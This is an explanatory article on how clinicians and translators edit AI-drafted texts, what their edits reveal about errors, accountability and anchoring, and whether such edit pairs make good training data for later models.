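# Human editing of AI drafts: who answers for the text, and whether the edits should train the next model

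## What is an edit of an AI draft, and what does it record?

In many workplaces an AI system now writes the first version of a text, and a person checks it before anyone relies on it. Doctors work this way with notes of patient visits, translators with machine translations, and office workers with emails. The system's version is the AI draft, the person who checks it is the reviewer, and the version that the reviewer signs, sends or publishes is the final text. This practice raises the questions of who answers for a text that someone corrected but did not write, and whether developers should train later models on the corrections.

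At a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. She and the patient decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the clinical note, wrote "Continue tacrolimus." It is unclear from Yazdany's slides, *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), whether she caught the error before signing the note.

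### Approving, rejecting and editing

A reviewer faced with that draft can approve it, reject it or edit it, and each act leaves something different behind.

If a hospital stores only a doctor's signature, its records show that the doctor approved the whole note, but not how closely they read it. At the same workshop, the emergency physician John Lee described a doctor who signs a scribe's note in five seconds between patients, which he said is often what "human in the loop" amounts to (*AI in Clinical Practice*). UCSF has no technical means of confirming that a physician read a note before signing it, according to *Take note* (2026), a survey of the scribe market in the trade magazine Medical Economics.

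Rejecting a draft records that it was unsuitable, but not which line was wrong or what should have replaced it. Sometimes the rejection has little to do with the draft. Yazdany never uses the scribe's version of the assessment and plan, the part of a note where the doctor sets out a diagnosis and next steps, because writing it is part of how she thinks a case through, so she would presumably reject even a flawless version.

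An edit produces a new text. If the doctor replaces "Continue" with "Stop", the record shows where the error was and what she put in its place. She also becomes the author of part of the note, even if only of one word.

That trace matters because doctors seldom leave any other record of a scribe's mistakes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into a scribe's app. Across 50,123 visits, the doctors left written feedback on 467, less than 1%, and 415 of the 470 doctors left none. Among the comments that touched on safety, the largest group (18.5%) concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses and wrong instructions. Dai and colleagues caution against assuming that doctors who left no feedback were satisfied, since a doctor may fix an error without reporting it. The difference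 between the draft and the signed note is then the only sign of the mistake.

### Scribes, post-editing and human feedback

Most of what researchers know about such corrections comes from medicine, from translation and from the training of language models.

An AI scribe records the conversation in the exam room, drops the small talk, and sorts the clinical content into the standard sections of a note. The doctor reads the note, makes any necessary changes, and signs it into the patient's electronic record. About 70% of UCSF physicians use an AI scribe. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reported that 40% of 598 British general practitioners surveyed did too. The University of Edinburgh review it describes found that doctors remain responsible for the note's content, which shifts their role from writing the record to editing it.

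Translators have done this work for longer, and they call it post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. The international standard for this work (ISO 2017) distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing aims at a product comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only at a text that readers can understand. The level matters to anyone studying the corrections, because a light post-edit may contain clumsy sentences that the post-editor noticed but was told to ignore. In a survey reported by Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, 90 to 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing.

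ISO notes that post-editing involves three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. A medical note drafted by an AI scribe is similar, except that the source is the patient's visit. A translator can compare the draft with the original line by line, but a doctor often has only her memory of the conversation. A missing symptom is therefore harder for her to catch than a wrong one, because nothing on the page reminds her of it.

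In the training of language models, people give their judgments for the sake of the model, and nobody signs anything. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same request, and people hired for the purpose mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better, make a preference pair. (A later method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.)

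Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler. Developers give the model an input and a text they want it to produce, then adjust the model to make each next word of that text more probable. SFT therefore requires somebody to write good texts rather than choose between existing ones, as in RLHF.

Edits interest developers because they supply two kinds of training data. The final text can serve as a target for SFT, and the draft and final text together can serve as a preference pair. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024) points out that the preference is more or less guaranteed, because a post-editor receives one text and makes another that is meant to be better. An RLHF annotator has to choose between two texts, which is hard when both are plausible translations, since one may be more fluent and the other more faithful. Yet publishers of translations typically discard the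 raw machine output after post-editing, and with it the evidence of what the post-editor thought was wrong.

People also produce the two kinds of data for different reasons. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) observe that annotators label pairs because they are paid, whereas users edit because they need the text, and infer that edits will be of reasonable quality. The inference seems fair for someone writing an important email. It is weaker for Lee's doctor with five seconds to spare, and even a conscientious user has a reason to stop once the text is good enough for its purpose. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may improve a draft only part of the way.

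### Edit pairs and edit distance

The basic unit of data is the edit pair, which consists of an AI draft and the final text made from it. A useful record also includes the context, which is the input the model received before writing the draft. For an email assistant, that might be the user's request, the existing document and a calendar. Without the context, nobody can tell whether "stop" corrected the scribe's mishearing or recorded a decision the doctor made after the patient had left.

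An approved draft also yields an edit pair, but its two halves are identical. Misra and colleagues call this an empty edit. Empty edits can be very common. In the English–Russian translations that Berger and colleagues used for training, post-editors left 5,263 of 9,290 segments unchanged. An empty edit can still serve as a target for SFT, but it contains no preference, because a preference requires two different texts.

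To say how much a reviewer changed, researchers use edit distance. They count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the draft into the final text, and usually divide by the length of the text. Translation researchers have their own version, human-targeted translation edit rate or HTER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced to judge translation systems. In the form now common,

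HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the final text

where moving a run of words to another place counts as one edit, however long the run and however far it travels.

The measure is "human-targeted" because the plainer translation edit rate (TER) can penalize differences in wording that don't change the meaning. TER compares the machine's output with a translation that somebody wrote independently. Snover and colleagues give the example of a machine translation that began "this week the Saudis denied information", where the reference had "Saudi Arabia denied this week information". The machine also dropped "American" from before "New York Times". Turning the machine's sentence into the reference takes one move, two substitutions and one insertion. Those four edits against a 13-word reference give a rate of 31%, although the meaning is the same apart from the missing word. For HTER,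 a person corrects the machine's output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the researchers count edits to that corrected version. In their test, this lowered the average rate from 49.6% to 33.5%.

Two details of the original study affect how to read such figures today. Snover and colleagues trained their annotators to make as few changes as possible, and warned that scores rise a great deal without that instruction. Doctors who edit AI drafts get no such training. The study also divided by the length of the older reference translations, not of the corrected text, so that annotators could not lower their scores by writing at length. Later work such as *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017) divides by the number of words in the reference, which in ordinary post-editing is the corrected text.

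The larger problem is that edit distance measures how much text changed, not what the change meant. In a 200-word note, replacing "continue" with "stop" changes one word, or 0.5% of the note, and reverses the patient's treatment. Turning the same note from bullet points into prose might take 80 edits, or 40%, without changing any facts. The usual counting rules widen this gap, since TER treats each punctuation mark as a word and each wrong capital letter as an edit, and converting bullets to sentences changes many of both. *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes*, in Alberta Doctors' Digest, describes another one-word error, in which a note records pain in the left knee when the patient complained of the right. In that scenario, the mistake is carried into an X-ray request and then into a referral for surgery.

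Edit distance is therefore weak evidence of a draft's safety or quality. Misra and colleagues build their method on the assumption that more editing means a more deficient draft, which is reasonable if the aim is to save users typing but would be a poor way to rank drafts by danger. Taylor (2026) reports that doctors in one pilot changed a median of 9.0% of the words in scribe notes, but a hospital cannot tell from that figure alone whether they were correcting doses or punctuation.

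The amount of editing also depends on the editor. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) found that specialists in language technology changed more than translators did, by over ten HTER points. The study suggests that translators hold back because they know the conventions of post-editing, but the two groups did not correct an identical set of texts, which may explain some of the gap. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 13.5% of clinicians edited far more heavily than the rest, probably because they restructured whole drafts.

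A better description of an edit has to look at its content. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) splits each edit pair into "atomic edits", each containing all the changes a clinician made for a single reason. It then separates edits that alter clinical content from those that alter only format or style. A clinical edit may correct a factual error, restore something omitted, condense, make a statement more or less specific, or change how confident it sounds. Under this scheme, the tacrolimus correction is one clinical edit, and the conversion to prose is one stylistic edit even though it involved 80 changes. A drawback is that somebody has to guess the clinician's reason from the text, a task Jeong and colleagues gave to a language model.

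### Accountability, liability and moral responsibility

Suppose "Continue tacrolimus" had stayed in the note, and the patient kept taking the drug and came to harm. Someone would ask the doctor who signed the note why it said that. Accountability means having to explain a text and answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a sanction, and it can fall on parties who never saw the note, such as the hospital that employs the doctor. Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves blame, which depends at least partly on what she knew and what she could have done.

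People often use "responsible" for all of these, and arguments about AI drafts go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another. Medical Economics reports that most scribe contracts require the physician to sign off on all output and include broad disclaimers of the vendor's liability. Such a clause may affect who pays, but it cannot make a doctor more blameworthy for missing a line that her schedule gave her no time to read. A person can take on accountability by announcing it. Lee closed his slides with a statement that he had built them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that a human had reviewed, edited and delivered them, "Accountable end to end." The audience learns from this whom to ask about an error, but not how much of the text he changed.

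An edit to an AI draft is evidence of what the reviewer checked, so it bears on both who should answer for the text and whether developers should train later models on the corrections. A doctor who changes "continue" to "stop" in a 200-word note has almost certainly read that line and found it wrong. She left the other 199 words unchanged, and she may have read and agreed with them or never looked at them. Her signature still covers all 200 words, and supervised fine-tuning on the final text would train the next model to write all 200.

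## What do reviewers change, and what do they miss?

Researchers have used two methods to study how people review AI drafts. Some compare the drafts with the notes that doctors signed. This shows what doctors change in ordinary practice but not what they miss, because nobody checks the signed notes against the visits. Others plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures what reviewers miss, but in simulations where no patient can be harmed.

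### How much doctors change

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports how much they edited and how often the drafts were wrong. The scribe's vendor supplied the percentage of words changed for 960 of the notes. The median was 9.0%, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unchanged.

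The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, scoring each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk), assuming nobody corrected it. They found at least one error scored 4 or 5 in 19 drafts (5.3%). One draft wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, a mistake much like "Continue tacrolimus". Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

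Some dangerous drafts may have gone into the record unedited, but the pilot can't show this, even with the 14.9% and the 5.3% taken together. Taylor doesn't match the error ratings to the edits or report whether physicians corrected the errors they rated. They probably corrected most of them, since a doctor who has just filled in a form about a serious error is unlikely to sign the draft without fixing it.

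The pilot does show that editing and error are only loosely related. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family physicians changed a median of 8.3%, although at least one of their drafts scored below 2 out of 4. Only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part, so the difference may reflect personal habit more than specialty.

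Research at the University of California, Irvine, also points to habit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* sorted 207 clinicians by how much they changed the vocabulary of their drafts. It classed 13.5% as heavy editors and 84.5% as moderate editors, while four clinicians (1.9%) showed no change in any section. Specialty did not significantly explain the differences. The measure counts everyday medical expressions such as "high blood pressure", so it might miss other edits, such as a corrected dose, and the four clinicians may have made some of these. Even so, a hospital's average editing rate can combine clinicians who edit heavily with a few who may not be reviewing at all.

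### What they change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final texts of 200 notes edited by 73 Irvine clinicians. They divided the changes into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that contained a change, and eight coders labelled them. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. A unit could carry several labels, so the figures overlap. Changes of terminology accounted for 11.6%, and changes of tone or certainty for 7.2%.

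One draft gave a patient's dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In other drafts, clinicians corrected the side of the body or changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit.

However, the coding scheme may understate how much clinicians edit for style. Seven of its 11 labels cover clinical content, and none covers shortening or rearranging, although Guo and colleagues report that clinicians often did both. In the larger Irvine dataset of 35,439 notes, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* found that everyday medical terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final text, and professional terms by 29.1%. Clinicians were mostly cutting, with only 1.2% of the deleted everyday terms replaced with a professional equivalent from the researchers' dictionary.

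Comparing two texts also cannot establish which one was right. Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the visits and did not check the accuracy of either version. A dose that a clinician adds, for instance, may come from the patient's chart, and such an edit is poor training data for a model that never had the chart.

Irvine researchers have also studied hedging, the use of words such as "likely" and "possible" to soften a claim. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging to reworded text that had none, and in 3,135 they removed it entirely. When they replaced one hedge with another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly". Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

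The evidence that editing adds hedging is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. In the sections with any hedging, the reworded text grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80, and longer text usually contains more hedges. The total number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, but the rate fell slightly, from about 5.5 per 100 words to 5.3. The researchers' word list also has 386 terms for doubt and only 46 for certainty, so added text is more likely to be counted as doubt.

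Clinicians say they add hedges on purpose. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine, most of whom had used the AI scribe for more than 50 visits. Several complained that when they said "possibly" during a visit, the scribe wrote the diagnosis as definite. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong.

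In the interviews, clinicians gave four main reasons for editing. Seventeen of the 30 mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Twenty-five wanted the detail expected in their specialty, and often restored things the scribe had left out, especially symptoms the patient had denied. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 wanted a note that was shorter or read more professionally. The interviewers showed everyone prepared examples of edits, which may have prompted some of these answers, and the participants were volunteers from one institution. But if the counts are roughly right, many edits have little to do with mistakes by the scribe. For example, a neurosurgeon who adds the number of weeks of physical therapy before an operation may be writing for the insurance company.

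### What they miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to measure how many errors get past the reviewer, which none of the evidence above shows. *PcMED Project's Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes the study. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts as needed and send them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medication and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

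Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and one physician caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

The last two sets of figures imply that at least four physicians edited a draft and still sent it with the error, since at least 13 missed the error and at most nine sent that draft unedited. Neither summary mentions this. A hospital that counted only unedited drafts as unreviewed would overlook these cases.

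The experiment was small, with twenty physicians from one hospital system, and people may take less care over a fictitious patient than a real one. There was also no comparison with physicians who wrote their own replies, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. Still, the experiment shows that experienced doctors can read and approve a faulty draft and feel comfortable doing so. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

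One likely explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Checking takes effort, and even conscientious people do less of it when they rarely find errors. Fourteen of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, so a physician who read every line carefully would usually have found nothing serious to fix. Biro and colleagues suggest that attention may have flagged for this reason, and they note that this complacency increases as a system becomes more reliable.

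A draft also gives the physician an answer before she has formed one of her own. A physician who has just read that a child probably has a stomach virus may go back to the parent's message and find vomiting, which fits, without asking what else would cause it. (This pull of a first version, called anchoring, can also affect a reviewer's wording and judgment when the draft contains no error.)

Omissions are particularly hard to catch because nothing on the page points to them, so the reviewer has to work out what a good note would contain. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same point. It also reports that omissions account for most scribe errors. Omissions affected 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts, while invented content affected 1.47% of the sentences in notes. But assessors classed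 44% of the invented content as capable of major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

In the Davis pilot, too, omissions were the most common error, and physicians found them in 18% of the drafts they rated. The true figure may be higher, because physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could report only the omissions they noticed. Dai and colleagues studied feedback from scribe users, who also could report only the omissions they noticed. Of the safety-related comments in that feedback, 15.1% concerned missing or incomplete accounts of discussions, for instance about the risks of surgery.

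Biro's experiment offers only slight support for the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed that the draft had left out the possibility of ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the misspelled medication and the outdated vaccine advice, which were both in the text. With four errors and 20 physicians, the difference could easily be chance.

### Whether the edits improve the draft

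Reviewers are there to catch errors, but some of their edits may make a good draft worse. Google tested this in July 2025 with g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text chat but must not give them a diagnosis or advice. g-AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and decides whether to send the message. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews and wrote the same documents. The reviewing physicians did not know who or what had written each draft. Independent physicians later rated the documents before and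 after editing.

The reviewers reported a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections across all the drafts. Yet the independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care, including in the diagnoses and treatment plans. Editing g-AMIE's drafts improved the quality of the diagnosis in four scenarios out of 60 and lowered it in 13. Edits to the human drafts improved it more often, in 12 scenarios for the physicians' drafts and ten for the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

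The reviewers may have had less to add to g-AMIE's drafts because those drafts were better to begin with. According to an automated rater, g-AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians. If that is the reason, the benefit of human editing should shrink further as models improve, and the model g-AMIE used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is already several generations old.

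Vedadi and colleagues are more cautious, with reason. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater who values completeness may mark that down even if a busy colleague would welcome it. Reviewers and raters may also have had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the billing office. Vedadi and colleagues doubt whether rating scales designed for human notes remain valid for AI-drafted ones.

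Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected invented details, an improvement the ratings may not reflect. The reviewers could check doubtful statements against the transcript instead of relying on memory. But they had never spoken to the patient, whereas a doctor who edits a scribe's note was in the room. The study therefore applies more to supervising an AI that sees patients than to reviewing a scribe's notes.

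Older research on dictation is more encouraging about human review. Before AI scribes, many doctors dictated their notes and speech-recognition software typed them up. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In that study, a professional transcriptionist first corrected the software's text, and then the doctor who had dictated the note checked and signed it.

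Few clinics that use scribes today reproduce those conditions. The transcriptionist's whole job was to correct the text, while a doctor reviews a scribe's note between patients. The task was also simpler, because the software was supposed to type exactly what the doctor said. Any departure was an error, and misheard words often make no sense in context. A scribe has to choose what to leave out, and its sentences are fluent even when they are wrong. The dictation study shows that review can remove most errors when someone has the time and a clear standard to check against, but it doesn't show that a tired doctor working alone will do as well.

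### What editing costs

Careful review takes time, and the draft is mainly meant to save time. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing AI replies to patients' messages would need. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system and set aside 144,000 to train models. Their evaluation used 700 test messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

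For each message, an AI judge compared a model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written. It worked out precision, the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A long draft that includes everything the clinician wanted has high recall but low precision, because she has to delete the rest. Seegmiller and colleagues treat the F1 score as the proportion of editing that a draft would save. Their best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, so by this measure a clinician would still have to do about three quarters of the editing.

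That result is less damning than it sounds, because when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24. Two competent people answering the same message evidently write quite different things, and the measure counts every difference as an edit. In practice, a doctor who received a colleague's sensible reply would probably send most of it. The 26% figure therefore measures how closely a draft resembles what a particular clinician wrote, and may well overstate how much she would change if she saw the draft first.

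The comparison is more useful for showing what the drafts lack. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies and 2% of replies from models without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 34% of clinicians' replies and 89% of those models' replies. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, wrote about constant nausea. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The AI draft instead suggested a change of diet, and a doctor skimming it would have found nothing false.

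*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's account of the research, warns that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one. The research can't confirm this because no clinician edited a live draft and nobody measured time. Timothy Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed that AI drafts would help substantially only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of the content. He also said that colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

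TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University measured a saving of about 20 seconds per reply when clinicians used a draft, but that reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication (2025)*, 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts the system offered them. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no response, and every draft added to the reviewing work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt that their burden had eased.

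When the tool saves this little time, a few extra seconds of checking can cancel the saving. A doctor under pressure to show that the tool makes her faster then has an incentive to read the drafts less closely, and her employer has an incentive not to ask how closely she reads them.

### Editing over months of use

If reviewers become more complacent as a tool becomes more reliable, doctors will probably edit less as they get used to a scribe. The Davis pilot lasted only two months, too short to test this. Guo and colleagues sampled notes written over more than ten months but did not check whether editing changed over that time, and they acknowledge that it may change with experience.

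Even a clear decline in editing would be hard to interpret. Doctors might be reading less carefully, or the vendor might have improved the scribe. In the New York study, professionals used 12% of the drafts at first and 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the model, so a change in the tool can change how people use it. Some of the Irvine clinicians have also changed how they speak during visits. They now describe a rash aloud when a patient points to it, or recite the treatment plan at the end, so that the scribe picks it up. This should make their drafts more complete, so that they need fewer edits.

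Taylor recommends that hospitals track both heavily edited and unedited notes as a sign of changing vigilance. This is easy and worth doing, but it can't distinguish a careful doctor who gets good drafts from a careless one. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, or plant errors in the drafts as Biro and colleagues did.

The difference matters because better drafts don't guarantee safer notes. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch nine out of ten of them. One final note in 200 then contains a serious error. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only half the errors, the rate in final notes is still one in 200. The edit pairs would look much better, with fewer corrections and more drafts approved unchanged, even though the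 risk to patients would be the same.

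## Does an edited draft differ from what the editor would have written alone?

Because of anchoring, a reviewer can correct every error in an AI draft and still sign a text she would not have written herself. If a draft lists three possible diagnoses, a doctor may correct a detail in the second and never think of a fourth.

An edit pair can't show whether the edited draft differs from what the editor would have written alone, because it doesn't include that text. In the most direct test, researchers ask the same people to write from scratch and to edit AI drafts, then compare the results. If the edited texts resemble the drafts more than they resemble the people's own writing, the drafts have shaped them. The comparison doesn't show why, though. The draft may have persuaded the editor, she may have thought it good enough, or she may have kept a paragraph she agreed with but wouldn't have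 bothered to write herself.

### Doctors' replies to patients

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, ran an early test of this kind in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used GPT-4 to write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered the messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until the replies were fit to send. Each physician handled 26 messages in each stage, and 56 of the 100 messages went to two physicians.

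The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians labelled each reply's content using ten categories. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts, but it differed sharply from the physicians' own replies. The drafts included more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things changed than the physicians' own replies did. They less often included advice to come in or an account of what the doctor would do next.

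Part of this gap probably comes from the effort of typing. A busy physician who writes 34 words gives the instruction and leaves out the explanation, though she may agree with everything the draft adds. But the effort of typing can't explain a missing instruction to come in, which takes only a few words. If the edited replies also left out such instructions, as their overall similarity to the drafts suggests, then the drafts changed the physicians' advice as well as the length of their replies.

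Chen and colleagues also measured how much two physicians agreed on the content of a reply, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.10 for the replies they wrote themselves and 0.52 for the edited ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. A simpler explanation is that two people who start from the same 169 words and change few of them will end up with similar texts, whether or not they thought about the content. Both explanations imply that the agreement came from the draft.

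Physicians can evidently recognize that a draft is dangerous and still anchor on it, keeping most of the model's approach when they edit. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the physicians judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more that it could cause death. Usually the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. According to Harvard Medical School's summary of the research, *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without editing.

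Models have improved since then. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate draft replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the records company Epic scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while a hospital's own systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the better drafts to need much less editing. The study didn't compare the drafts with replies that clinicians had written alone, so it doesn't measure anchoring. But if clinicians edit better drafts less, more of the model's choices will reach the patient.

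### Post-editese

Translation researchers have looked for the same effect for longer. Translations tend to be simpler and more standardized than texts originally written in the same language, and they carry traces of the source language. "Post-editese" is the claim that post-edited machine translations show these features more strongly than translations people write from scratch. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) tested this claim in six comparisons, using three collections of news and subtitles.

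| Measure | What it captures | Post-edits compared with fresh translations |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | Different words ÷ total words | Lower in all six, by 1.2 to 4.8% |
| Lexical density | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs ÷ total words | Lower in all six, by 0.5 to 4.3% |
| Sentence length | Difference in length from the source sentence | Closer to the source in five of six |
| Grammatical sequence | Whether the order of word classes resembles the source or the target language | Closer to the source language in all six |

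The raw machine output had an even less varied vocabulary than the post-edits in every comparison. Toral infers that post-editors add variety but do not reach the level of someone translating from scratch, because the machine's version has primed them.

Two of the three collections may make the effect look stronger than it is. Their post-editors did only light post-editing, so they had little reason to improve acceptable wording. In one of the two, the human translators had also worked from Czech originals, while the machines translated versions of those texts in other languages. The third collection, Chinese news translated into English, avoids both problems, since professionals did the fresh translation and the full post-editing. It showed the largest fall in lexical variety (4.8%) but the smallest in lexical density (0.5%). The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim about vocabulary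 than for the claim about density.

Not everyone has found post-editese. Toral describes a 2017 experiment by Joke Daems and colleagues with news translated from English into Dutch. Neither translation students nor a classifier that used 55 linguistic features could pick out the post-edited articles.

Professional work gives a mixed picture. Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, collected real translations into French from the European Investment Bank, a sports organization and an insurance company. They measured how many ways translators rendered each source word, and how evenly they used them:

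H(s) = −Σ p(s→tᵢ) × log₂ p(s→tᵢ)

Here p(s→tᵢ) is the share of cases in which translators render the source word s as tᵢ. A word that translators always render the same way scores 0. A word with two translations scores 1 if translators use both equally often, and about 0.47 if they use one 90% of the time.

Post-edited texts scored 7.8% lower for variety than fresh translations at both the sports organization and the insurer, but only 1.5% lower at the bank, where the difference was not statistically significant. Raw output from the translation system DeepL scored 22% lower at the bank and 26% lower at the sports organization, so post-editors seem to restore most of the missing variety. The results for sentence structure conflicted, and the bank's post-editors rearranged word groups more than its translators did.

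The result also depends on the choice of measure. Volkart and Bouillon's earlier paper, *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, reported that post-edited English–French texts were lexically poorer. It used the data from which they later drew the bank's texts. The comparison is also weakened because the fresh and post-edited translations came from different source documents. A language service may well send its more repetitive documents to the machine, which would make the post-edits less varied even if the machine's draft did not anchor the editors.

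The dispute is thus more about whether post-editese is a general feature of post-editing than about whether it ever occurs. In *Are post-editese features really universal?* (2023), Volkart and Bouillon found that the language pair and the translation system both strongly influenced it, as one would expect if the edited text keeps features of the particular draft it started from.

### When a language model writes the draft

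Drafts from language models may not have the poor vocabulary of older machine translation. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) asked four professional literary translators to put parts of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. Each translated one part from scratch and edited machine drafts of others. Two linguists counted the places where the Italian departed creatively from the English, and the researchers multiplied the rate of these departures by an automatic quality score. Texts edited from GPT-4 drafts scored 26.5%, translations from scratch scored 25.5%, and texts edited from drafts by the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 20.1%. Editing GPT-4's drafts took 64 minutes in total, compared with 116 for translating from scratch.

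Four translators are too few for the one-point gap between GPT-4 and fresh translation to mean much. A post-edited text can also be as creative as the translator's own without being the text she would have written. Atwood describes a "cheap do-it-yourself enlightenment handbook" for halfwits. A translator working from scratch called it, roughly, a shoddy manual of self-revelation for suckers. GPT-3.5's draft began "Una specie di manuale economico" ("a kind of cheap manual"), and the post-editor changed the word for "cheap" but kept "a kind of manual". The draft's influence evidently varies by sentence, because in another one, about wetting the bed, the post-editor abandoned the draft's wording and arrived at almost exactly the words of the fresh translation.

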